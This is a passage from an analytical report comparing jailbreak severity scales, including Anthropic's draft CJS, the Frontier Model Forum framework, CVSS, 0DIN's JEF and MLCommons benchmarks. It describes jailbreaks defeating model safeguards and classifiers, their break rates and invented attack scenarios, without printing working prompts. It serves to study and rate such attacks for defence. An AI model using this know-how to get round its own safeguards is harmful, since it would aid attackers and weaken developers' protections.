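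The draft's scoring may also understate differences in capability gain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a level covers three points and is five times as serious as the level below. Each point then multiplies harm by about 1.7, the cube root of five. The lowest capability gain above zero scores 1 and the highest scores 4, a difference of three points. If the other scores were equal, expert-level help with a devastating attack would therefore count as only about five times as serious as the slightest useful help, when the true ratio is surely much larger.

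Anthropic may have given capability gain extra weight to compensate. Mitchell describes three steps for discoverability: the technique is already public, a standard testing effort would find it, or it requires specialist work and confidential reporting. If those steps score 2, 1 and 0, capability gain has twice the range of discoverability. The other three axes combined could still outweigh it.

The most serious problem is at the bottom of the capability gain axis. A public technique that works on every kind of attack on the first try is rated CJS-0 if the assessor gives it a capability gain of 0. If the assessor gives it a 1, it receives full scores on the other three axes, and its level could jump by several steps. Whether a capability gain is zero or small depends on the baseline, and assessors are most likely to disagree about which baseline to use. The June dispute over Fable 5 was largely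 about this question. A cap would reduce the jump, for example by barring a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 from the top levels.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show why the baseline matters. Log4Shell is a real flaw in Log4j, free software that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and has a CVSS score of 10 out of 10. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it and scores three versions of this scenario.

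Two versions are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and rates as severe. The other version is set in the present, when Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic points out that the model does the same thing in every version and only the baseline changes.

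That result makes sense for a scale that measures what a jailbreak adds. It also means that a CJS level needs a date, because levels given to the same jailbreak in 2021 and 2026 may differ completely and both be correct.

The example is less convincing as a guide to how dangerous a model is. A model that found Log4Shell in 2021 would have had to work it out from the code. A present-day model may recognise it, because its training data probably includes thousands of descriptions of the flaw. The output would look the same, but only the 2021 model would have shown that it can find unknown flaws. An assessor who tests a jailbreak on famous flaws could therefore record a capability gain of zero and miss a serious ability. To avoid this, the assessor would have to test the jailbreak on flaws that were not public when the developer trained the model.

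Baselines can also move much faster than they did for Log4Shell. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as the first that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

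Fasano and colleagues published this analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI had already reached a similar view of the model's abilities. Its assessment, published on 17 September, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Under the CJS rules, GLM-5.3 becomes part of the baseline. A jailbreak that got a Claude model to build an attack might have had a large capability gain in May. By October the gain would have been smaller, or zero, if GLM-5.3 could build the same attack. The jailbreak's rating would have fallen while attackers as a whole became more capable. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

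This is correct for judging how much good it would do to fix this particular jailbreak, but it would mislead an official who wants to know how much danger the country faces, and in June some officials seem to have been asking something closer to that. The Frontier Model Forum had acknowledged in February that an ability that counts as advanced today "may become commonplace defensive practice in the future", a change that also benefits attackers.

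A moving baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If every developer compares its newest model with its rivals' latest releases, no single jailbreak may ever show a large capability gain, even though attackers can do far more after two years. Developers could address this by publishing two figures for capability gain, one measured against current tools and one against those available on a fixed date.

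Anthropic's draft also counts comparable public resources as existing tools, but Anthropic does not explain whether another company's model counts as it normally behaves or as it behaves after a jailbreak. Suppose two developers' models have the same dangerous ability and both are jailbroken. If jailbroken models count, each developer can point to the other's and report a capability gain of zero. If they do not count, both jailbreaks may rate as severe, although fixing only one of them would barely inconvenience an attacker. Counting only what a model does with its safeguards working seems better, because it keeps both developers responsible for their own failures.

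### A level that can rise but not fall

The level that comes from adding the scores is a floor. An assessor who thinks the calculation underestimates the real risk may raise the level, but nobody may lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of grounds for raising it:

- The jailbreak has produced something so serious that it demands a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
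- The developer has no way to block the technique soon, because it exploits a basic ability of the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other unresolved findings, and together they are much more dangerous.

Adding up the scores can underrate a jailbreak that produces a single serious output, so Anthropic makes an exception. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth because it worked on a single vulnerability. If the person who discovered the jailbreak kept it secret, it could also score 0 for discoverability. Its rating would then depend only on capability gain and ease of weaponization, even though Log4Shell put a large part of the internet at risk. In such a case, Anthropic allows the assessor to raise the level even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

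The lack of a quick fix is a more doubtful reason. Security specialists usually count how hard a flaw is to fix toward its priority, not its severity. Anthropic could reply that attackers have longer to use a jailbreak that has no quick fix, so the total harm is greater. But then two jailbreaks that do equal damage each day would get different levels because one company's engineers work faster.

Raising a score because findings can be combined is easier to justify. One technique might get a dangerous request past a classifier but not stop the model from refusing, while another overcomes the refusal but is blocked by the classifier, so each would achieve little alone. It is less clear whether an assessor could raise the score of such a jailbreak if it had scored zero for capability gain. Anthropic's instruction that scoring "stops here" suggests not, which would exclude some of the combinations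 this ground seems meant to cover.

The floor makes sense when a developer rates jailbreaks of its own products. The developer is tempted to understate their severity, and a rule against lowering the calculated rating removes one way to do so. But the rule also biases ratings upwards. Suppose the calculation rates 20 of 100 jailbreaks one level too high and 20 one level too low, so that the errors cancel out on average. If assessors correct all 20 low ratings but can't lower the high ones, the average rating ends up a fifth of a level too high.

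If enough minor jailbreaks receive high ratings, engineers will stop treating a high rating as urgent, even though one fifth of a level is a small difference and overstating a risk is usually safer than understating it. The four axes also leave out some good reasons to lower a rating. Resilient Cyber objects that Anthropic's criteria omit what a jailbroken model can reach and do, and contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live systems by itself. Under the floor rule, an assessor could raise the level for the model with access to live systems but could not lower it for the chatbot.

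The floor applies only to the total, so an assessor who thinks the result is too high, or wants it lower, can still revise the individual scores. Choosing a more generous baseline might turn a capability gain of 1 into 0, which would make the rating CJS-0 without anyone using an override. So the floor probably inflates ratings and restrains developers less than it appears to. A requirement to publish the baseline and the reasons for each score would do more to prevent understatement.

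### Should a secret technique rate lower?

Discoverability makes a jailbreak's level depend partly on who knows about it. There is a reasonable case for this, since a public technique can reach thousands of people within a day, while one that a single research team has found and reported may never hurt anyone.

Anthropic's July draft is unclear about how to score a jailbreak that is kept confidential. On 30 June, Anthropic tied a low score to techniques that require specialist knowledge. The July draft gives a 0 to a technique that takes months of specialist work "and/or" one that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential. It gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. A simple trick that one researcher has discovered and kept secret fits both descriptions, so it could receive either score.

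The higher score is better in that case, because other people can still find the same trick even if one researcher keeps it secret. According to CNAS, officials heard in June that several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5.

Even a technique that is hard to find can leak. Someone may steal the report, a colleague may talk, or the researcher may publish after losing patience with the developer. Keeping a technique confidential is also awkward when it works on several companies' models. Gleave and his co-authors found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of frontier models with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. A researcher who wants to warn another company has to find their own way to do so.

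After a leak, the discoverability score would rise from zero to the maximum in a day, although neither the model nor the technique had changed. A government that had accepted a moderate rating the week before might feel misled, because the danger had already existed then and the leak had only made it more likely.

Using secrecy to set a jailbreak's priority instead of its severity would avoid this, because a leak would make the deadline for a fix earlier without changing the severity level. If Anthropic prefers to keep discoverability in the sum, an assessor could give two levels, one for now and one for when the technique becomes public. The second level would require replacing only one score, with no extra testing, and would show everyone in advance how much the severity level depends on secrecy.

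### From Anthropic's draft to the Forum's framework

The framework the Frontier Model Forum released in November has four categories that closely match Anthropic's axes. Capability gain kept its name. Breadth became capability scope, ease of weaponization became ease of deployment, and discoverability became ease of discovery.

Some definitions may have changed along with the names. An industry body has more reason than a single company to count how many developers' models a technique works on, so its "scope" may be wider than Anthropic's "breadth". "Deployment" could cover misuse that stops short of a running attack, such as gathering information about a target. If assessors take "ease of discovery" literally, it measures how hard a technique is to find, regardless of whether the finder keeps it secret. That reading would remove the contradiction over simple techniques that one person keeps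 secret.

The Forum's framework probably grew out of Anthropic's draft, but the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic published its outline and draft by early July, and the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications through the end of that month includes nothing on rating jailbreaks. The closest item is a May brief on information sharing and incident response. Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in June, and those three companies and Anthropic all helped write the Forum's version. Both documents also deal only with cyber threats.

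In the July draft, Anthropic credits its industry partners and the government but does not mention the Forum. OpenAI helped write the Forum's framework, but Anthropic had not named OpenAI among the partners working on the rubric. The companies may have revised the draft together, or may have kept its four questions and written new scoring rules.

The draft's most distinctive features are three scoring rules: the stop at zero capability gain, the simple sum and the floor. A framework could keep all four axes but rate the same jailbreak differently if it changed any one of these rules. A jailbreak given a CJS level in July would therefore need to be scored again to get a rating under the Forum's framework.

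## What does the framework borrow from CVSS, and where does the comparison fail?

Anthropic cited CVSS in the footnotes of its 30 June proposal, as Resilient Cyber noticed, and Ferreira called the Forum's framework "CVSS-style". The framework resembles CVSS mostly in method. In both, an assessor answers set questions about a single flaw, and a rule turns the answers into a rating. But the questions differ more than their names suggest, and jailbreaks differ from software flaws in ways that change what a rating can mean.

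### How CVSS scores a flaw

FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS and lets anyone use it for free. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* contains the rules for version 3.1. A newer version exists, but 3.1 is easier to follow because it has a single published formula.

The main result is the base score, which depends on eight answers.

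| Metric | Question | Answers and their values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker be? | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical contact 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for low and high if scope changes) |
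| User interaction | Must someone else do something, such as open a file? | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope | Can the damage cross a security boundary? | Unchanged or changed (this selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality | How much protected data does the attacker see? | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
| Availability | How much can the attacker shut down? | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

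The first four metrics measure exploitability, and the last three measure impact. The assessor first combines the impact values *C*, *I* and *A* into an impact sub-score, *ISS*:

*ISS* = 1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)

The rest of the calculation depends on scope:

- If scope is unchanged, impact = 6.42 × *ISS*.
- If scope is changed, impact = 7.52 × (*ISS* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*ISS* − 0.02)^15.
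- In both cases, exploitability = 8.22 × the product of the four exploitability values.

The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope is changed. The assessor caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. If impact is zero or less, the base score is 0.

A FIRST committee fitted the constants in the CVSS formula to its own severity judgments instead of deriving them from a theory of harm. It sorted real flaws into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it gave roughly the same groups. The committee tolerated errors of about half a point, so a flaw that belongs in the high band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9, may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

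### Log4Shell, step by step

Log4Shell, the flaw that Anthropic used to illustrate its draft, let an attacker take over a machine by getting text of their choice into its logs. Its entry in the public CVE list of known software flaws, MITRE's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), includes a CVSS assessment in which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the most severe answer to all eight questions. An attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet without an account, special conditions or anyone's help, and the damage could be total and spread beyond the vulnerable program.

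1. The impact sub-score is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148.
2. Scope is changed, so impact is 7.52 × 0.8858 − 3.25 × 0.8948^15, which is 6.66 − 0.61, or 6.05.
3. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.
4. The total is 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89), or about 10.7, which the cap reduces to 10.0.

The intermediate results match the sub-scores of 6.0 and 3.9 in Versio.io's summary of Log4Shell, *CVE-2021-44228* (2021). Log4Shell would have scored 9.8 if its scope had been rated unchanged.

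In CVSS, impact can contribute about 6 points and exploitability about 4, so damage counts for more than the ease of causing it. Even so, a large difference in impact can be nearly offset by a large difference in exploitability. With scope unchanged, a flaw that gives total control but is as hard as possible to exploit scores 6.0, while one that leaks only a little data but is as easy as possible to exploit scores 5.3, and both are rated medium. The invented jailbreaks of the industrial controller and the public message board involve the same trade-off, and CVSS would not decisively rank one above the other either.

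The score also doesn't depend on how many machines run Log4j. FIRST excludes the number of customers from CVSS, so a flaw with the same eight answers in a program with a dozen users would also score 10.0.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the scope question with separate questions about damage to the vulnerable system and to "subsequent systems", meaning anything else the attack harms, which can include human safety. It also split attack complexity in two. Version 3.1 rated complexity "high" both when an attacker had to defeat a purpose-built defence and when the attacker only had to retry until the timing was right. Version 4.0 moved the second case into a new metric called attack requirements.

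FIRST replaced the formula as well. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the new metrics allow about 15 million combinations of answers, far too many for volunteers to rank. The committee grouped them into 270 sets and repeatedly asked experts which of two sets was more severe. It ranked the sets with Elo, the method used to rank chess players from their game results, and then fitted the ranking to the old scale of 0 to 10. Five of the committee's more than 30 members marked where they thought low, medium, high and critical should begin, and the committee averaged their answers.

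A version 4.0 score therefore reflects how experts would rank a flaw against other flaws. It does not measure harm, and an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4. Anthropic makes a stronger claim for its exponential CJS levels, with less support. Ranking by comparison also avoids a weakness of Anthropic's simple sum, because it doesn't require assuming that a point on one axis equals a point on another. The Forum could try the same method with modest effort, since four categories with five levels each would give only 625 combinations.

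The other important change is to how CVSS scores are labelled. FIRST had always intended the base score to be a starting point. In version 3.1, optional temporal metrics adjust it for things that change, such as whether attack code is in circulation, and environmental metrics adjust it for a particular organisation's defences. Version 4.0 renames the temporal group "threat" and labels each combination of metrics, so that CVSS-B is a base score alone and CVSS-BTE includes threat and environment. The base score assumes a reasonable worst case, and threat information can lower it. FIRST made that reduction larger in response to complaints that many base scores were too high. In Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the calculated level is a minimum that an assessor may only raise.

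### Which parts correspond

| Jailbreak category | Closest part of CVSS 3.1 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Impact | Both count only what the attack adds. CVSS compares it with the access the attacker already had to one system, while capability gain compares it with the tools available to attackers generally. |
| Ease of deployment | Exploitability | Assessors using CVSS assume an attacker who knows the target well. Ease of deployment depends on how much skill a person needs. |
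| Scope | None | CVSS does not count how many tasks or products one technique works on. |
| Ease of discovery | None in the base score | FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw. |

Impact in CVSS most closely matches capability gain in the framework. FIRST gives the example of an attacker who can already read a system's files and uses a flaw to change them. The assessor scores only the new ability to make changes. Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it gives no credit for attack code that a weaker model could also write. But an assessor can usually look up what access an attacker had to one system, whereas people constantly argue about what tools are available to attackers.

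"Scope" is the word most likely to mislead a security specialist. It is a matter of degree in the Forum's framework, but in CVSS 3.1 it is a yes-or-no question about whether a flaw's effects cross a security boundary. Scope is changed if a flaw in a sandboxed program lets an attacker reach the rest of the computer. It is unchanged if a flaw in a web application exposes a database that only that application uses, because FIRST counts the database as part of the application. A universal jailbreak might therefore have the widest possible scope in the Forum's sense and leave scope unchanged in the CVSS sense.

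CVSS also differs from the Forum's framework in how it treats discovery, which bears on whether a secret technique should rate lower. Ease of discovery is one of the four main categories in the Forum's framework. The closest equivalent in FIRST's CVSS 3.1 is a temporal metric called exploit code maturity, which rises as working attack code becomes easier to get. Publicity can therefore affect an adjusted score but not the base score.

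The two invented cases from the beginning, the shop assistant that insults a customer and the model that helps a beginner break into a hospital, show why the Forum didn't simply apply CVSS to jailbreaks. In neither case does the attacker steal the AI company's data, alter its systems or take its service offline, so all three CVSS impact values are zero and both jailbreaks score 0.

The assessor might object that FIRST's definition of a high integrity loss includes "a complete loss of protection", and that a jailbreak defeats a protection. On that reading, both jailbreaks score 7.5 if anyone can use both models without an account. CVSS gives the insult and the hospital break-in the same score under either reading, because they differ in what a person then does elsewhere.

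### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

An attacker who uses a typical software flaw can expect the attack to work every time, and FIRST treats this as the normal case. Its attack requirements metric covers attacks that "may succeed only occasionally", but the assessor can record only whether the conditions that make an attack unreliable are present. The success rate matters much more for jailbreaks. In Gray Swan's chemical weapons tests, the average break rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If two techniques succeeded at those rates and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts with the first technique and about 12 with the second.

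An unreliable jailbreak may still be usable if the attacker can recognise a good answer and the developer doesn't close the account before one appears. Its severity therefore depends partly on the developer's monitoring, which the assessor may know little about. Other jailbreaks rarely fail. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, for *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attacks got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. A rating that gave the measured success rate alongside the level would let readers tell these cases apart.

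Software flaws and jailbreaks also tend to hurt different people. An organisation that ran Log4j was the likely victim of Log4Shell, and it could install the repair. CVSS relies on this, because organisations fill in its environmental metrics about themselves. The hospital in the invented case may not be a customer of the AI company. It can't repair the model and will probably never hear of the jailbreak, so nobody can adjust the score for local conditions. The company that rates the jailbreak bears little of the direct harm.

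CVSS version 4.0 partly accounts for victims other than the system's owner by scoring the impact on subsequent systems. But FIRST tells assessors to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, and it is hard to be confident about what a stranger will do with a model's help.

The CVSS arrangement fits better when a company gives an AI model access to its own systems and an attacker turns the model against it. In that case, the company is the victim and knows what the model can reach. Resilient Cyber wants jailbreak ratings to include this kind of context, but it expects most organisations to skip this work, as they did with CVSS.

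Jailbreaks are also repaired differently from software flaws. MITRE records that version 2.15.0 of Log4j turned the dangerous behaviour off by default and that version 2.16.0 removed it, so an administrator can check the installed version to see which fix it has. When an AI company blocks a jailbreak, it usually retrains a classifier on its own servers, and outsiders have no version number to check. The repair is often partial, like the classifier that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Unlike an ordinary patch, the change reaches every customer at once without anyone having to install it, but it does not help people who run their own downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

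Releasing a new model may not fix a jailbreak either. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Jailbreaks may also lack a shared public identifier like the CVE numbers given to software flaws. CVE-2021-44228 refers only to Log4Shell, and MITRE's entry links to notices about it from Cisco, Siemens, Intel, Microsoft and Apple, so a security team that reads all five knows they concern the same flaw. Without a shared identifier, two companies could give the same jailbreak technique different ratings under different names, and nobody would notice the conflict.

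Assigning identifying numbers to jailbreaks would be harder than assigning them to software vulnerabilities. People can reword a jailbreak endlessly, so someone has to decide when a variant counts as a new technique. A public description precise enough to identify a jailbreak might also teach people how to use it, but restricting access to the description that goes with each number would avoid this. The Forum's members already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, which seems a natural place to start.

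The most fundamental difference is how ratings change over time. A CVSS base score is meant to stay constant, and Log4Shell's is still 10.0. Version 3.1's temporal metrics can reduce the overall score, but even the lowest values for all three multiply the base score by about 0.8 (0.91 × 0.95 × 0.92), so a 10.0 can't fall below 8.0. Log4Shell would get 9.5, because an official fix exists but so does reliable attack code. By contrast, a jailbreak that only finds Log4Shell has gone from severe to CJS-0 over the same period, because Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time.

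Neither approach is wrong, since CVSS describes the flaw and Anthropic's draft describes what the flaw adds. But CVSS scores the parts that stay constant separately from the parts that change, while Anthropic's draft adds them together. The Forum could instead record what the jailbroken model did, which will not change, separately from how much that added on the date of the assessment.

The framework could also adopt FIRST's rule that anyone who publishes a CVSS score must publish the answers behind it, in a short code called a vector string. The code abbreviates each of the eight answers. For example, AV:N means the attack vector is the network. A reader who disagrees with the score can then see which answer to dispute.

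### How severity became priority

The organisation that maintains a product, or a third party acting for it, normally publishes only the base score. Customers are supposed to add the threat and environmental metrics themselves, which takes time and information. Many people therefore came to use the base score, which was freely available. It is also easy to write into a rule, because a manager who tells staff to repair everything above 7.0 within a month can check whether they did.

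According to Resilient Cyber, for years the US federal government used base scores as the main input for its repair deadlines, and much of the private sector did the same. FIRST now says that base scores measure severity and warns against using them alone to assess risk.

Resilient Cyber cites research published by the Association for Computing Machinery which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was equivalent to choosing them at random. This finding concerns how well scores match the risk of attack, which a base score is not meant to predict. Attackers pick flaws based on factors such as how many machines are exposed and whether exploit code already exists. The fault lay mainly with the people who used the score to decide what to fix first.

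Security specialists built two tools to fill the gap. One, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw within the next 30 days. It draws on more than 1,400 features of each flaw and on data from companies and groups that watch for attacks. Resilient Cyber reports that a team using EPSS can cover the same risk as one using CVSS with one-eighth of the repair work. But EPSS does not account for how much a particular machine matters to its owner.

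The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions, and the answers lead directly to a decision about how to respond, without a score. MITRE's entry for Log4Shell includes three of CISA's answers: attackers are actively exploiting the flaw, they can automate the attack, and it gives them total control. On 10 December 2021, the day the CVE entry appeared, CISA had added Log4Shell to its list of flaws known to be under attack. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal bodies with SSVC. Resilient Cyber notes, however, that the data SSVC depends on is still incomplete.

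A jailbreak version of EPSS is probably some way off. EPSS can be trained on past attacks because software flaws have CVE numbers and many organisations watch for attempts to exploit them. Jailbreak use shows up mainly in the logs of the company that owns the model, which would be hard to pool with other companies' logs without shared identifiers. SSVC would be much easier to adapt. A decision tree could branch on whether anyone is misusing the technique, how many people can reach the affected model, and whether the capability gain is large.

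### Is a rough common scale still better than none?

Resilient Cyber worries that AI companies will repeat the history of CVSS, with crude severity scores leading to box-ticking while the real risks go unaddressed. The jailbreak ratings partly guard against this because ease of deployment and ease of discovery reflect how soon a technique could cause harm. But a rating that appears to include urgency may give people less reason to look for other information, and none of the four categories measures whether anyone is actually misusing the jailbreak or how many people can reach the model. A regulator that ordered a shutdown whenever a jailbreak reached the top level would repeat the mistake of acting on a severity score without checking the actual risk.

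The reply to criticism of CVSS is that security teams were worse off before it, when they had to translate between incompatible scales. Resilient Cyber, which criticizes CVSS itself, describes wasted effort and inconsistent priorities in those years and considers repeating that situation with jailbreaks the worst outcome.

CVSS's record supports the reply in another way. Researchers found that base scores were a poor guide to risk by checking them against real attacks, which they could do only because people had scored a huge number of flaws by the same rules. Nobody could run that check on jailbreak ratings if every AI company used a private scale. The Forum plans to find out whether higher ratings correspond to greater danger, and it needs a large set of comparable ratings to do so.

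The reply seems right about communication, but it is weaker once somebody attaches consequences to a score, because rules tend to stay in place after the evidence stops supporting them. CVSS had been in use for nearly two decades when CISA dropped it as the basis for federal deadlines, and FIRST's own warnings had not changed the practice. A rough scale can improve through use, but it is easier to revise before laws or contracts refer to its levels.

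## What other scoring systems exist, and what do they count?

0DIN, a business that pays security researchers for the jailbreaks they report, was scoring jailbreaks before Anthropic drafted CJS. Its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) gives each technique a score from 0 to 10, and 0DIN presents it as a counterpart to CVSS. JEF mostly measures how widely a technique works, while CJS starts from what an attacker gains, so the two can rank the same jailbreaks in opposite orders.

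### How JEF scores a technique

The current formula, from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, multiplies out to:

JEF score = 2.5 × *BV* + 1.5 × *BM* + 3 × *RT* + 3 × *FD*

Each of the four terms runs from 0 to 1.

- *BV* (vendor blast radius) is the share of AI companies whose models the technique works on. 0DIN caps the number of companies at five.
- *BM* (model blast radius) is the share of individual models it works on, with a cap of 31.
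- *RT* (retargetability) is the share of forbidden subjects it works on. A technique that cannot be adapted to other subjects gets 0.
- *FD* (output fidelity) is the average quality of the answers, as a fraction of a perfect score.

In JEF, 70% of the score depends on how widely a technique works across companies, models and subjects, and 30% depends on the content of the answers. The score does not account for how much skill the technique takes or how hard it is to find.

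0DIN measures fidelity with standard tests. Four of the current five are requests for instructions for making methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent and weaponised anthrax, and the fifth is a request for text from the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. Software checks the drug and weapon answers for essential ingredients and conditions, and measures how much the book answer overlaps with the real text. These checks are quick and easy to repeat, but they can't establish that a recipe would work.

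JEF originally had four tests, one of which involved asking Chinese models about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Getting an answer was a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the developers had meant to block it, but few people outside China would call the answer harmful.

By March 2026, 0DIN had learned from a year of reports that attackers reuse one technique across many subjects. In *JEF Framework Expansion*, Thal (2026) announced that JEF now had seven scoring modules. Four were new: fentanyl, anthrax, the misuse of gene editing and a general copyright module. The other three came from the original four, and Tiananmen Square was no longer on the active list. 0DIN also made its scoring work inside two widely used testing tools, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. None of the seven modules covers cyberattacks, the only subject of CJS and the Forum's framework.

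### How 0DIN uses the scores

0DIN runs every submitted prompt against all the models in its programme and pays a reward if any one of them scores at least 70%, or 80% for Harry Potter. The technique must also work on at least one model outside the Grok, Mistral and Command R families, which 0DIN considers too prone to breaking their own rules. 0DIN uses the full JEF score to help sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month, and prints the score on every vulnerability it discloses.

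0DIN has a commercial interest in this scale. Besides running the bounty programme, it sells a scanner that tests customers' models with more than 450 attack probes, and the scanner is easier to sell if jailbreaks look numerous and serious. AI companies have the opposite incentive when they rate their own products. 0DIN has published its formula and code, so anyone can check the arithmetic, and its commercial interest is more likely to affect what the formula counts than how the score is calculated.

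One real case shows how much those choices matter. In 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, an earlier account of JEF, the company scored a technique that the security firm HiddenLayer had published as a universal jailbreak. 0DIN tried it on 15 models from seven companies and counted any result of 20% or more as a success:

- On the methamphetamine test, it worked on nine models from five companies.
- On the nerve agent test, it worked on four models, and none scored above 37%.
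- On the Harry Potter test, it worked on none.

The answers from successful attacks had an average fidelity of only 41%. The cap on models was then 10, so *BV* was 1, *BM* was 0.9, *RT* was 0.66 and *FD* was 0.41. With their weights, the four terms add up to

2.5 + 1.35 + 1.98 + 1.23 = 7.06

and 0DIN called the technique a substantial discovery.

Five of the nine models came from xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Under the bounty rules of the time, a technique that worked only on those companies' models would not have earned a reward on this test, because 0DIN considered them too permissive. Yet without those five models, and with the other terms unchanged, *BV* and *BM* would both fall to 0.4 and the score to 4.8. If 0DIN divided all nine models by its current cap of 31, the score would be about 6.1, although the technique would be just as dangerous.

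### Spread or gain?

Two invented jailbreaks show how far JEF and CJS can disagree. Suppose that 0DIN adds a sixth test, on cyberattacks.

The textbook jailbreak works on nearly every model. It gets them to recite the Harry Potter chapter and explain an old, well-documented attack on websites, but it fails on requests about drugs and weapons. The break-in jailbreak works on only one leading model, and only for cyberattacks. It gives a beginner expert help with breaking into most company networks, works on the first try, and is already public.

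| | Textbook jailbreak | Break-in jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | 5 of 5 = 1 | 1 of 5 = 0.2 |
| Models affected | 28 of 31 = 0.90 | 1 of 31 = 0.03 |
| Retargetability | 2 of 6 = 0.33 | 0 |
| Output fidelity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **JEF score** | **7.7** | **3.4** |
| **CJS level** | **CJS-0** | **CJS-4** |

The sum is 7.7 for the textbook jailbreak (2.5 + 1.35 + 1 + 2.85) and 3.4 for the break-in jailbreak (0.5 + 0.05 + 0 + 2.85).

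Anthropic's scale ranks the two jailbreaks in the opposite order. The textbook jailbreak provides no capability gain, because libraries have the book and tutorials explain the old attack, so its scoring stops at CJS-0. The break-in jailbreak gets the highest score on all four axes. Anthropic's draft does not count the number of companies and models affected, which makes up 40% of a JEF score. The Forum's scope category may give that number some weight, but capability gain should still separate these two cases.

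Output fidelity measures how complete an answer is, so a complete account of something everyone knows can score as high as a complete account of something only a few experts know. Fidelity also has limited influence on the total score. A technique that worked on every model and every subject would score 7.6 even if its answers averaged only 20% for fidelity.

JEF has the practical advantage of needing no baseline. Two teams that run the same prompt on the same models should get similar scores without first agreeing on what attackers could already do, the question that divided Anthropic and the government in June. Leaving that question out is acceptable for deciding which companies to warn about a technique, but what attackers could already do is the most important fact in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to keep online.

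### MLCommons grades models, not techniques

A JEF score summarises one jailbreak technique's results across AI models. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons instead scores one model across techniques, by running a fixed set of known attacks against it and averaging the results. Gray Swan's break rates and the costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also describe individual models across techniques, as does the index from Artificial Analysis, which combines four public tests with an adversarial test of its own.

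*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, which tested 39 text models on 1,200 harmful requests each. Each model received every request in plain form and then in several versions, each rewritten with a publicly known jailbreak technique. Another AI model judged whether each answer broke MLCommons' safety standard. The main result, the resilience gap, is the percentage of safe answers to the plain requests minus the percentage of safe answers to the rewritten ones.

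Under attack, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. MLCommons also grades each model from Poor to Excellent, based mainly on how its rate of unsafe answers compares with a reference model's. Under attack, 29 of the 39 models dropped one grade and six dropped two. Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models and did not name them.

The outcome depended heavily on which techniques Goel and colleagues included. Almost every technique cut at least one model's safe answers by more than 30 points, but the weakest had a negligible effect overall. The benchmark weights all techniques equally, so adding weak ones makes every model look more robust, even though a real attacker would use the technique that works best. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that the benchmark does not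 rank attack techniques.

MLCommons' version 0.7, from February 2026, covered how to choose attack techniques and included no new grades. MLCommons argued that organisations were testing against informal collections of attacks, so nobody could check a claim of broad coverage. It published a taxonomy that sorts single-message attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns each attack to exactly one category. At its most detailed level, the taxonomy has 17 types. These are too few to give each jailbreak its own identifier, as CVE numbers do for software flaws, but they could help two companies notice that they may be rating the same technique.

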